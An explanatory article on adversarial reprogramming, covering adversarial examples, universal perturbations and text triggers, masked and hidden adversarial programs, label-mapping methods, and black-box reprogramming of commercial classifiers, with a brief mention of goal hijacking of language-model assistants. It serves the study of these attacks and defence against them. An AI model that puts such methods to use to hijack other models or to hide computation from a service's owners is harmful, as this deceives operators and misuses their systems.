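# Adversarial reprogramming: making a neural network do a task the attacker chose

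## What adversarial reprogramming is

Adversarial reprogramming makes a trained neural network do a task it wasn't trained for by changing only its inputs. The attacker finds one alteration that can be applied to every input, feeds the altered inputs to the network, and interprets its ordinary outputs as answers to the new task. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein introduced the technique at Google Brain in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), where they made six image classifiers count squares and recognise handwritten digits and small photographs.

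The network under attack is the *victim model*. Its owners trained it for the *original task*, and the attacker makes it perform the *attacker's task*. The *adversarial program* is the learned change to the input, and the *label mapping* is the rule for translating the victim model's outputs into answers to the attacker's task. Researchers who use the technique to adapt models rather than attack them often call it model reprogramming.

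### Classifiers, gradients and access

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Image classifiers often use the 1,000 classes, such as goldfish, white shark and ostrich, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Given a picture, such a classifier returns a probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and its answer is the class with the highest probability.

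Training a classifier requires a measure of its error, called the loss. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient contains, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight changed slightly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on many examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Once the weights stop changing, they are frozen.

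The same arithmetic also gives slopes for the input. With the weights frozen, one can calculate how the loss would change if a single pixel became slightly brighter. The white-box attacks described below all start from that calculation.

Text complicates matters slightly. A language network works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and swaps each token for an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. Slopes exist for the embeddings, but a slightly changed embedding usually doesn't match any token. An attacker who works with real words therefore has to use the slopes to choose among whole tokens.

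How much of this an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, they can see the weights and compute gradients through the model. The 2018 attack assumed this kind of access. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs. *ReproMIA* (Huang, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses reprogramming to test whether a given record was in a model's training data, and notes that the owners of commercial models seldom grant white-box access. A black-box attacker also has a limited query budget, because sending many queries costs money and may attract attention.

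### From a wrong answer to a new function

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The attack is *untargeted* if any wrong answer will do. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a recipe with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss, and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. Each pixel shifts by a small amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss. In one test, a network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In the best-known example, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change too slight to notice.

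A *targeted* attack names the wrong answer in advance. Elsayed and colleagues mention a claimant who doctors accident photographs so that an insurer's model overestimates the damage; a random error would be no use to that person. The recipe barely changes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, gives the two versions side by side, and the targeted one replaces the correct label y with the wanted label t and flips the sign:

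x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t))

The pixels now move so as to make t more likely.

Both methods compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked instead for one small pattern v that changes a classifier's label on most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current v fails to change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest further change that would move that image into another class, adds it to v, and trims v back to the permitted size. It stops once v changes the labels of a large enough share of the set.

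They tried this on six ImageNet networks, allowing no pixel to change by more than 10 when the largest pixel value in an image averages about 250. The patterns changed the label on between 77.8% and 93.7% of pictures not used to compute them. They built most of the patterns from 10,000 pictures, but for one network 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, were enough to change more than 30% of labels. Anyone who has such a pattern can apply it to a new image with a single addition and no further access to the model. However, the attacker doesn't choose the new labels, and most of the altered images ended up in a handful of dominant classes.

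An attacker can combine the two ideas by looking for a single alteration that drives every input to one chosen answer. Elsayed and colleagues cite a patch that makes many models answer "toaster" when someone places it in a camera's view. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) built the equivalent for text, a short run of tokens that goes in front of any input. Their search puts a filler such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts and computes the gradient of the loss for the wanted label with respect to the filler's embeddings. It uses that gradient to estimate how much swapping in each token in the vocabulary would lower the loss, keeps the most promising swaps, and repeats.

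The search produced "zoning tapping fiennes" against a model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Putting those three words in front of positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the word "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. Nonsense triggers like "zoning tapping fiennes" are easy to spot, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes an attempt to find triggers that read like natural language.

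A perfect trigger of this kind makes the classifier a constant function that labels every review "negative". Reprogramming also uses one fixed alteration, but the attacker wants the output to vary with the input, according to a rule the attacker chooses. Wallace and colleagues' search lowers the average loss over many texts, using the same target label for all of them. If the target label instead depends on the input, the search becomes a search for an adversarial program. A universal targeted attack is therefore the special case of reprogramming in which the attacker's function is constant.

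Elsayed and colleagues stress that the attacker never has to compute the desired output for each new input. The attacker needs examples with known answers to learn the program, but after that the victim model supplies the answers. With an ordinary targeted attack, someone sorting handwritten digits could make a classifier output "goldfish" for every picture of a 1, but they would first have to know which pictures showed a 1, and would then have no need of the classifier.

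### The general form

Write f for the victim model and g for the function the attacker wants to compute. The inputs x of the attacker's task need not look anything like the inputs f expects; they may be smaller images, or not photographs at all. Elsayed and colleagues therefore put one function in front of the model and one behind it, and look for settings that make the following true:

h_g(f(h_f(x))) = g(x)

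In the formula, the input transformation h_f first turns x into something f can accept. The frozen model f then processes it like any other input, and the output mapping h_g (the label mapping) turns f's output into an answer to the attacker's task. The adjustable numbers, which the paper calls θ, are the adversarial program. In the simplest version, they are all in h_f, and h_g is a fixed list that the attacker writes beforehand.

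The attacker aims for this equality, but in practice it holds for most inputs but not all. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) therefore requires only that the combination approximate the attacker's function well. The usual measure is *reprogramming accuracy*, the share of unseen inputs from the attacker's task that the reprogrammed model labels correctly.

Elsayed and colleagues allow h_f to be any "consistent transformation" between the two formats. It has to be consistent because an attacker who could alter each input differently could encode the answer in the alteration, which would be a targeted attack again. The size of the alteration is not restricted. A claimant with doctored photographs has to keep the changes small so that a person won't notice them. Someone who submits their own pictures to a classifier may have nobody to deceive, so the program can be as conspicuous as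 they like, though the 2018 paper shows that an attacker can also hide it.

### One digit, from input to answer

An attacker who wants a frozen ImageNet classifier to read handwritten digits first writes a label mapping, assigning the first ten ImageNet classes to the digits 0 to 9. ImageNet's usual order begins with tench, goldfish and white shark, so "goldfish" stands for 1. The pairing is arbitrary. When Elsayed and colleagues had ImageNet classifiers count squares, "white shark" meant three squares and "ostrich" meant ten.

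To make the program, the attacker places a small picture of a digit in the middle of an image of the size the classifier expects and fills the surrounding frame with adjustable pixels. They run the classifier and look up the probability of the class that stands for the correct digit. (The paper also uses h_g for this lookup, although here it maps the attacker's label to the ImageNet label.) If the digit is a 1 and "goldfish" has a low probability, the loss is high, and the gradient shows which way to change each frame pixel to lower the loss. The attacker adjusts the frame, leaves the weights alone, and repeats this with many digits, updating the same frame each time.

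Once the frame is finished, the attacker puts a digit that wasn't used in training inside it and submits the whole picture. The classifier gives its highest probability to "goldfish", although the picture contains no fish, and the attacker interprets this as "1". When the attacker puts a different digit in the same frame, the classifier gives its highest probability to another of the ten classes.

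At this stage, the victim model performs nearly all the computation. The attacker only stores one frame, pastes digits into it and consults a list of ten entries. Elsayed and colleagues therefore describe the attack as a form of parasitic computing, in which an outsider gets a system to carry out computations it wasn't designed for.

The general form also limits what an attacker can achieve. *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (Ye, Chen and Liu, 2026) analyses the case in which the victim model reveals only its final label. The paper splits the gap between a reprogrammed model and the best possible predictor for the task into two parts. One part comes from having too few examples and shrinks as the attacker collects more. This part depends on how many different patterns of victim labels the input transformation can produce, and on how many ways the label mapping can rename them.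 The other part remains however much data there is. If every available frame sends both 3s and 8s to "ostrich", no label mapping can separate them afterwards. A label mapping that is too restricted can also add to this permanent error.

### How it differs from transfer learning

Reusing a trained network for a new task is an old idea. The usual method is transfer learning, which changes the network's weights by training some or all of it further on data from the new task. Elsayed and colleagues also wanted to reuse a trained network, but an attacker normally cannot alter the model and has to work entirely through the input. They also wanted a method that might work when the two tasks involve very different data.

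The survey *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction from the perspective of people adapting models for ordinary use: reprogramming adapts the task to the model instead of adapting the model to the task, as transfer learning does. The number of values to train therefore depends on the size of the inputs and outputs and hardly at all on the size of the network. A frame around a 28-pixel digit in a 299-pixel colour image has about 266,000 adjustable values, whether the network has a million weights or a billion. Fine-tuning usually involves training far more values, although retraining only a small part of a network can involve fewer values than reprogramming.

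The boundary between reprogramming and transfer learning is somewhat blurry. A common, simple form of transfer learning also leaves the network's weights unchanged, but it trains a new linear classifier on the network's internal features, so it needs access to them. Reprogramming works only with the network's inputs and outputs. However, the survey's definition of reprogramming includes methods that map outputs to labels with a trained matrix, which is fairly close to training a linear classifier. The difference is clearest in the 2018 version, where the label mapping is a fixed list and the attacker trains only the input.

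Elsayed and colleagues had reprogrammed only image classifiers, but they listed attackers turning AI assistants into spies or spam bots as one possible consequence. An assistant built on a language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text through the same input, so the stranger may be able to make it drop its assigned task for one they chose. This is called *goal hijacking*, and it looks much like adversarial reprogramming done in ordinary language.

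## Reprogramming image classifiers with an added pattern

The attack by Elsayed and colleagues transforms the input with two lines of arithmetic. It trains only a single array of numbers, W, which has the same shape as the images the classifier accepts.

### Building the picture

A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. An image 299 pixels wide and 299 high therefore holds 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, and W has one adjustable number for each of them. The attacker's own image is smaller. A handwritten digit, for example, is 28 pixels square. The attacker places it in the middle of an empty full-size image, X̃, and computes

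P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

X_adv = X̃ + P

M is a mask, an array with a 0 wherever the digit goes and a 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two arrays entry by entry, so W ⊙ M keeps the numbers in the frame and sets those under the digit to zero. The digit covers 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 values, less than 1% of the classifier's input, and leaves 265,851 to train.

The function tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. For example, it turns 2 into about 0.96. The ImageNet classifiers in the experiments take pixel values in the same range, from −1 (darkest) to 1 (brightest), so W can take any value during training and the adversarial program P will still consist of valid pixels. Because X̃ is zero in the frame and P is zero in the middle, adding them places the digit in the middle of the pattern.

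Elsayed and colleagues included the mask so that readers could see the digit and the program separately. The method also works without the mask, if the program extends under the digit and the two are added together.

### Training the pattern

Write Pr(y | X) for the probability that the classifier gives to ImageNet class y when it receives picture X, and y_adv for the correct answer in the attacker's task, such as the digit 1. The label mapping h_g turns y_adv into the ImageNet class that stands for it, or into a set of several classes. The attacker looks for the W that makes the following as small as possible over the training images:

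−log Pr(h_g(y_adv) | X_adv) + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the usual classification loss. It is about 6.9 when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes, and it falls towards zero as the classifier becomes confident in the class the attacker wants.

In the second term, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in W, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. This term is meant to reduce overfitting, which happens when a trained pattern exploits quirks of the training images that don't recur in new ones. Elsayed and colleagues set λ to 0.05 for most of the digit experiments and 0.01 for counting. These small values can still produce a large penalty because the sum has so many terms. If all 265,851 numbers had a size of 0.1, the penalty at λ = 0.05 would be about 133, far more than the classification loss. Training therefore tends to leave a pixel near mid-grey unless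 changing it helps.

For a single entry W_j, the gradient is

g_j · (1 − tanh²(W_j)) · M_j + 2λW_j

where g_j is the rate at which the classification loss changes with that pixel value. The factor after it comes from tanh. It equals 1 when W_j is 0 and drops to about 0.01 when W_j is 3, so a pixel that is nearly black or nearly at full brightness hardly moves any more. The last part pulls every entry back towards zero. Under the digit, where M_j is 0, only that pull remains.

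Elsayed and colleagues made the updates with Adam, a standard optimizer that gives each value its own step size, based on running averages of its recent gradients and their squares. The overall step size, or learning rate, started at 0.05 and shrank at regular intervals. To make the Inception V3 network read digits, they used 60,000 updates of 400 images each. That is 24 million images, or about 400 passes through the 60,000 training digits. Their hardest task, sorting small photographs, took 90 million images. Each image requires one run forwards and one backwards through the network, so the attacker does a lot of computing before the network can do the new task.

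### Why the pattern needs no size limit

*Security Matters* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018), a survey of adversarial machine learning, distinguishes two ways to set up an ordinary attack. An attacker can look for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, or fix the largest permitted change and maximize the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer. Both limit the size of the change because the altered picture must still pass for the original. A digit in a patterned frame doesn't have to look like any other image, so the only hard limit on the pattern is the range of valid pixel values, which tanh enforces. The penalty on W discourages large values but doesn't forbid them.

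Ordinary perturbations tend to resemble fine noise, which people overlook, but an adversarial program can be smooth. *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming*, a July 2018 blog post that re-implemented the method, replaced the weight penalty with a way of encouraging smoothness: blurring both W and its gradients during training and gradually reducing the blur. The smooth program worked about as well as those in the original paper.

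### Counting squares and reading digits

Elsayed and colleagues attacked six convolutional networks with publicly available weights. The networks come from the Inception and ResNet families, which differ in how they connect their layers, and they label between 75.6% and 80.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The table gives their percentage accuracy after reprogramming. Every task has ten classes, so random guessing would score about 10%.

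| Victim model | Counting squares | MNIST digits | Shuffled MNIST | CIFAR-10 photographs | Shuffled CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.53 | 97.09 | 69.11 | 55.78 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.46 | 97.15 | 66.83 | 56.18 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.44 | 96.83 | 67.19 | 55.07 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.34 | 96.91 | 62.10 | 56.24 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.64 | 96.78 | 63.01 | 56.12 |
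| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 94.96 | 97.17 | 58.58 | 56.14 |

For the counting task, they generated 36-by-36-pixel images, each with one to ten black-framed white squares placed at random in 16 possible positions. They tested each reprogrammed network on 100,000 such images, and accuracy ranged from 97.6% to 99.99%.

The square-counting result is weaker evidence than it looks. Placing one to ten squares in sixteen positions gives only 58,650 different pictures, so many of the 100,000 test images must have been copies of each other, and very likely of training images too. Each extra square also changes the total brightness by the same amount, so a network could get the count without picking out individual squares. The experiment does show that a fixed frame can make a classifier label the picture inside it by a rule its owners never trained it to use.

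The digits are a better test because they come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with a separate test set, so a program that only memorized its training images would fail on the new ones. The six networks scored between 94.96% and 97.53% on the test digits, within a percentage point of their scores on the training digits. MNIST is an easy dataset, though, and a plain linear classifier, one of the simplest trainable models, gets roughly 92%. The reprogrammed networks do clearly better than that, but their accuracy alone would not be a reason to use one for reading digits.

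Elsayed and colleagues trained a separate program for each network, and the programs for ResNets have a coarser texture than those for Inception networks. The blog author trained a program to make ResNet-18, a smaller network, read digits, then tried it on other networks. It made AlexNet, an older network, label almost every digit "jigsaw puzzle". The same happened with two larger ResNets. The program failed even on ResNet-18 when the input was a phone photograph of the finished picture. At least in these informal tests, an attacker needed a program fitted to the exact network and delivered as a clean digital file.

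### Sorting photographs

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, birds and trucks. Reprogramming raised the networks' accuracy on the test photographs from chance to between 58.58% and 69.11%. Convolutional networks trained directly on CIFAR-10 had passed 90% several years earlier.

Elsayed and colleagues report that a reprogrammed ImageNet classifier does about as well as a typical fully connected network, although it contains filters trained on more than a million photographs. Fully connected networks are much worse at recognising photographs than convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image so that each filter responds to a pattern of neighbouring pixels wherever it appears. In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer receives every pixel, and the design contains no information about which pixels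 are next to each other. Running the reprogrammed classifier takes the attacker almost no computation.

Overfitting explains little of the shortfall, because the networks scored only 60% to 73% even on the photographs used to train the programs. Elsayed and colleagues don't know why these scores were so low. A frame of pixels might be too limited for the task, or the optimizer might have failed to find a better frame.

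### Digits with scrambled pixels

The method might work because the attacker's images resemble the original ones. Pen strokes and photographs both have edges and curves, so a network's existing filters might respond usefully to a digit with only a little help from the added pattern. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues scrambled the pixels of the MNIST digits. The scrambled order has to be the same for every digit, because otherwise the network could learn from little except how much ink each digit contained. A fixed order preserves all the information, but a person sees only scattered dots.

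The networks classified the scrambled digits with 96.78% to 97.17% accuracy, and four of the six did better on them than on ordinary digits. Reprogramming therefore doesn't need inputs with the same spatial structure as photographs. The original training still seems to matter, since networks with random weights mostly did far worse on the ordinary digits. Elsayed and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of the paper that a transfer of knowledge between the two kinds of data "does not explain" the effect, but softened this to "does not completely explain" in the published version.

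The results on scrambled CIFAR-10 photographs support the more cautious wording. All six networks scored between 55% and 57%, which the paper again describes as comparable to a fully connected network. Scrambling the pixels makes no difference to a fully connected network, as long as the order is always the same, because its structure doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. The scores on the scrambled photographs therefore give a rough idea of how well the victim models can do without using the layout of a picture. On unscrambled photographs, the same networks scored between 2 points (ResNet V2 50) and 13 points (Inception V3) higher, so they did benefit from the layout, but much less than a network trained for the task.

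The researchers tuned the two sets of runs differently. They chose the optimizer, step size and λ separately for each network on the scrambled photographs, using held-out images, but mostly reused one set of values for the ordinary photographs. Equal tuning might have widened the gap.

### A network trained to resist adversarial examples

Adversarial training is one of the most common defences against adversarial examples. Altered images are generated during training and added to the training data with their correct labels, so that the network learns to ignore such changes. Elsayed and colleagues repeated the digit experiment on a version of Inception V3 trained in this way. It scored 97.52% on the test digits, against 97.53% for the ordinary Inception V3, so the defence made practically no difference to the attacker's results. The researchers did use somewhat more training for this network,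 about 30 million images instead of 24 million.

They give three reasons why the defence probably fails:

- Adversarial training teaches a network not to make particular mistakes on particular images, whereas the attacker here wants to give it a different job.
- The training uses small perturbations, and an adversarial program can change pixels by any amount.
- The network learns to resist changes to its original kind of data, and that resistance may not carry over to pictures of digits in a frame.

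All three reasons are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate them. Testing a program with a strict size limit on the adversarially trained network would show how much the second reason matters, because the experiments with faint programs used only the ordinary Inception V3. The defence result also comes from one network and one easy task, and a defence might look better on a harder task, where reprogramming is less accurate to begin with.

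### Small, faint and hidden programs

An attacker may not want to send someone else's service a digit surrounded by a strange pattern. Elsayed and colleagues tried three ways to make the attack less visible, all with Inception V3 and MNIST digits.

The researchers first reduced the number of pixels in the program. A program covering 55% of the picture classified digits with 96% accuracy, and one covering 24% reached 95%. A program covering only 5%, with about 13,400 trainable values, still reached 83%.

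They then kept the program large but made it faint by limiting the change to any pixel to 3%, 6% or 10%. The resulting pattern is nearly invisible, and the network still classifies the digits.

Finally, they hid the digit as well as the program inside an ordinary photograph:

P_X = α · tanh(shuffle(X̃) + W ⊙ shuffle(M))

X_adv = clip(X_ImageNet + P_X, [−1, 1])

The shuffle function scatters the digit's pixels across the picture, in the same order every time. The mask is shuffled the same way, so the program fills the places the digit's pixels don't occupy. Multiplying by the small number α makes the digit and the program faint. X_ImageNet is a photograph chosen at random from ImageNet, and clip cuts off any value outside the valid range. The attacker trains W as before. The result looks like the original photograph to a person, but the network's answer depends on the hidden digit.

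Accuracy ranged from 77% to 96% across the faint programs and the hidden ones. Hiding the digit as well lowered accuracy somewhat, but even the worst of these runs was far above the 10% expected from guessing. Elsayed and colleagues used a simple shuffle and an arbitrary photograph, and they note that an attacker who optimized the choice of photograph or used a more complicated scheme might do better and be harder to detect.

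The disguise works only when each image is viewed on its own. The method uses the same photograph for every digit, so a service that stored its users' queries would find many nearly identical images.

### Replications and later changes

The original code was never public, according to Shepherd, who reviewed the early papers in a guest post on a security research blog, but other people soon put implementations on GitHub. The July 2018 blog post describes reprogramming ResNet-18, which takes images 224 pixels wide, and reports 96.81% accuracy on MNIST with the masked frame. This independent check is in line with the results for the six larger networks.

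The author also suspected that a small digit in the middle of a large frame was a poor arrangement, so they enlarged the input to fill the whole picture and laid the program on top of it. Accuracy rose by one point to 97.87% after 15 passes through the data, compared with about 20 passes for the masked version. The gain is small and comes from one network, but the change requires nothing extra and lets the program and the input share pixels.

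By 2025, researchers who wanted to adapt vision models rather than attack them were calling the technique visual reprogramming. It appeals to them because they don't have to train and store a separate version of a model's weights for every task. Unlike the 2018 attacker, they also worry that somebody might use adversarial examples against their reprogrammed model. *Endowing Visual Reprogramming with Adversarial Robustness* reports that suitable choices in the reprogramming procedure can make such models more resistant to these attacks.

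Accuracy also depends on the label mapping, which assigns an ImageNet class to each CIFAR-10 class. The blog author's reprogrammed ResNet-18 scored 61.84% on CIFAR-10 with ten arbitrary ImageNet classes, and scored higher when the author chose the classes more carefully.

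## Matching the model's labels to the attacker's labels

Elsayed and colleagues used a fixed list in which the first ten ImageNet classes stood for the ten answers. There are about 10³⁰ ways to assign ten of the 1,000 classes to those answers.

Any such list requires the victim model to have at least as many classes as the attacker's task, because the attacker couldn't tell apart two answers that share a class. ImageNet classifiers have more than enough classes, but many deployed models don't. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, reprogrammed commercial image classifiers using only queries. One service returned only two labels, for images that are or aren't suitable for viewing at work. They used it for a task with two answers, deciding whether an image made from a brain scan came from a person with autism. To grade diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale,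 they needed another service, a content moderation tool with five labels.

### Several classes for one answer

When the victim model has spare classes, an attacker can give each answer a group of them. Tsai and colleagues average the probabilities within the group. If tench, goldfish and hammerhead all stand for autism, the score for autism is

h(autism) = (F(tench) + F(goldfish) + F(hammerhead)) / 3

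where F is the probability from the victim model. Averaging instead of adding stops an answer from scoring higher just because its group is larger.

In experiments on ImageNet classifiers, each answer was matched to five ImageNet classes for autism, and to ten for diabetic eye disease and for sorting skin lesions into seven kinds. Accuracy on ResNet 50 improved as more classes were matched to each answer, probably because it is easier for the adversarial program to push a picture towards any one of several classes than towards one particular class.

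### Choosing classes by counting

The attacker can also let the victim model's own behaviour decide the pairing. They put each training picture in a blank frame, submit it, and count how often each label comes back for each correct answer. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*, write this frequency-based mapping as

s*(t) = the label s that maximizes Pr(the model returns s | the correct answer is t)

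Once an answer has taken a label, no other answer can use it.

Suppose that an attacker wants to tell 3s from 8s using a model with four classes. They submit 100 pictures of each digit in a blank frame and get these invented counts:

| Label returned | Pictures of 3 | Pictures of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tench | 4 | 30 |
| Goldfish | 50 | 45 |
| White shark | 40 | 5 |
| Tiger shark | 6 | 20 |

A fixed list that uses the first two classes in order would make tench mean 3 and goldfish mean 8. It gets 4 + 45 = 49 of the 200 pictures right, or 24.5%. To build the frequency-based mapping, the attacker starts with the largest count in the table, 50, and makes goldfish mean 3. Goldfish is now taken, so 8 gets its next most common label, tench. This mapping gets 50 + 30 = 80 pictures right, or 40%.

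The best one-to-one mapping assigns white shark to 3 and goldfish to 8, which gets 85 pictures right. The greedy procedure misses it because its first step assigns goldfish to 3. The attacker can do much better by assigning every label to the digit that produces it more often. Goldfish and white shark then mean 3, tench and tiger shark mean 8, and 140 pictures (70%) are classified correctly. No rule that uses only the returned label can beat that on these counts.

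In experiments with a reprogrammed ResNet 50, Tsai and colleagues found that choosing groups of classes by frequency gave roughly 3 to 5 points more accuracy than choosing them at random, and that training converged faster.

### When the counts contain little information

Counting the model's labels helps only if pictures with different answers get different labels when the frame around them is blank. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* because they had used a fixed list of label matches in all 14 of their reprogramming tests, and a better list might have changed their conclusions. A 28-by-28-pixel digit fills only 1.6% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, and the rest is the same for every digit. Before the program was trained, the classifiers often put the pictures into one class or a handful, and accuracy with the fixed list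 was between 2.5% and 14.3%, about what guessing would give.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that frequency-based mapping could help with at most three of the ten classes, because the model rarely returned the other labels. They also cited the gain of under 5 points in the 2020 experiments. Grouping wouldn't have helped in the tests where reprogramming failed, because those victim models had ten classes for a ten-class task, with no extra classes to group.

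The argument is convincing for digits in a blank frame, but the mapping matters far more on some other tasks. Chen and colleagues reprogrammed ResNet-18 to recognise breeds of cats and dogs, and got 9.3% accuracy with a random mapping and 62.9% with a frequency-based one. ImageNet already includes beagles, boxers and bassets, so the model often puts a dog in the right class or a similar one, and a random mapping makes no use of this. The mapping made little difference on SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs, where accuracy was 73.5% with the random mapping and 73.1% with the frequency-based one.

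### Recounting while the program trains

A program changes the labels that the victim model returns, so a mapping based on blank frames goes out of date as the program is trained. Chen and colleagues saw this when they reprogrammed ResNet-18 to recognise 102 kinds of flower. When they recounted the labels with the finished program in place, several flowers had a different best match. The new matches included cardoon, egret and paper towel.

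Their remedy is iterative label mapping. At the start of each pass through the training data, they recount the labels with the current program in the frame, pair the classes again, and then train the program against the new pairs. Most changes to the pairing happen in the early passes. The final pairs are also easier to interpret than the starting ones. For example, "marigold" ends up paired with "orange", which has a similar colour and shape.

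Iterative mapping was more accurate than frequency-based mapping in 34 of the 39 combinations of 13 tasks and three networks, including a gain of 7.9 points on the flowers task with ResNet-18. In the other five, it was less accurate by 0.2 to 1.6 points. The gains tended to be largest on tasks with many classes, and the recounting made training only slightly slower.

*AutoVP* (2023), a framework for this kind of adaptation, includes the same recounting and also a rule that doesn't need any pictures. The rule uses the text half of CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a shared space, to turn the class names into embeddings. It then pairs each new class with the ImageNet class whose name has the closest embedding. This makes sense for dog breeds, but the digit 3 has no natural counterpart among ImageNet's names. When CLIP is the victim model, it needs no mapping because the user can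 type in the new class names.

### Weights instead of pairs

A one-to-one mapping ignores most of the victim model's output. In *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024) give the example of a dog photograph from CIFAR-10 that gets high scores for both "Chihuahua" and "basenji", but only one can count. They also found this flaw in the goldfish example, where the best match for automobiles was "moving van" but that label was already assigned to trucks.

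They therefore replace the list with a table of weights ω, with a row for each victim label s and a column for each answer t:

score(t) = Σₛ f(s) · ω(s, t)

Here f(s) is the model's raw score for label s, before conversion to a probability. A one-to-one mapping is the special case in which each column contains a single 1 and the rest are 0. In Bayesian-guided label mapping, each weight starts as an estimate of how likely answer t is when the model returns label s:

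ω(s, t) ∝ N(s, t) / (N(s) + λ)

N(s, t) is the number of training pictures with answer t that received label s, and N(s) is the total number that received label s. λ is set to 1, which avoids dividing by zero for labels that never appear and reduces the weight of labels that appear only once or twice. Each column is then rescaled to add up to 1, and the weights are recomputed on every pass as the program changes.

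Leaving out λ for simplicity, the invented counts give these weights:

| Label | Weight for 3 | Weight for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tench | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Goldfish | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| White shark | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Tiger shark | 0.13 | 0.34 |

Goldfish is the most common label for both digits but has only moderate weight, because it does little to distinguish them. If a new picture scores 5 for goldfish, 3 for tench and 1 for each shark, the totals are about 2.3 for the digit 3 and 2.6 for the digit 8, so the answer is 8. The frequency-based mapping would have answered 3, because it assigns goldfish to 3.

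For each picture, a second version, BLM+, adds the probability of each of the model's top K labels to the counts, instead of adding 1 for the top label. K is 15% of the number of answers, rounded down, so it is 15 for the 102 flowers and 1 for a ten-class task.

Cai and colleagues tested all these methods on ResNet-18 with a trained frame. The table gives percentage accuracy for five of their twelve tasks and the average over all twelve. The last column gives the accuracy when the weights are trained by gradient descent together with the program.

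| Task (number of classes) | Random | Frequency | Iterative | Bayesian | BLM+ | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers (102) | 11.0 | 20.0 | 27.9 | 44.4 | 50.1 | 76.7 |
| Cat and dog breeds (37) | 9.3 | 62.9 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 70.6 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (100) | 12.9 | 18.1 | 24.8 | 29.6 | 30.6 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (10) | 63.0 | 65.7 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
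| SVHN house numbers (10) | 73.5 | 73.1 | 75.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 82.1 |
| Average of twelve tasks | 27.2 | 37.2 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 56.3 |

Even without trained weights, the choice of mapping makes a 39-point difference on the flowers but less than 4 on CIFAR-10. SVHN is the only one of the twelve tasks on which iterative mapping beats both Bayesian versions. The paper suggests this is because SVHN's few, similar-looking classes end up with nearly the same weights.

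Recounting matters for the Bayesian method too. Computing the weights only once, at the start, lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 64.6% on SVHN and from 54.8% to 44.6% on traffic signs. Images in these two datasets look least like ImageNet photographs, so the program has to change the model's behaviour most.

The paper also proves that a probabilistic mapping is at least as accurate as a deterministic one, but only for the case of two victim labels and two answers. The experiments are stronger evidence. The average gain also appeared on a second network, ResNeXt-101, where BLM+ scored 53.8% and iterative mapping scored 50.0%.

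Trained weights usually score much higher than the other mappings, but for the flower task they add 102,000 trainable numbers after the model. They scored lower than BLM+ on CIFAR-10, 71.7% to 75.7%, when the program covered the whole picture instead of surrounding it. Ye and colleagues' 2025 survey groups Bayesian and trained weights together, since both multiply the model's output by a table of real numbers, and puts one-to-one mappings in a separate category.

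### Decoding the answer outside the model

The attacker applies all of these mappings on their own side, so someone who checks just the service's outputs will see only ordinary labels. In the moderation experiment, Tsai and colleagues used the five labels "safe", "gore", "drugs", "explicit nudity" and "suggestive nudity" as five grades of eye disease.

The attacker's options depend on how much of the output the service returns. Averaging and weighting both need a score for every class being combined. If a service returns only its top label, the attacker has to go back to a list that matches the model's labels to the attacker's, although several of the model's labels can still map to the same one. Choosing a mapping by counting predictions also takes queries, so Tsai and colleagues used random mappings on the commercial services.

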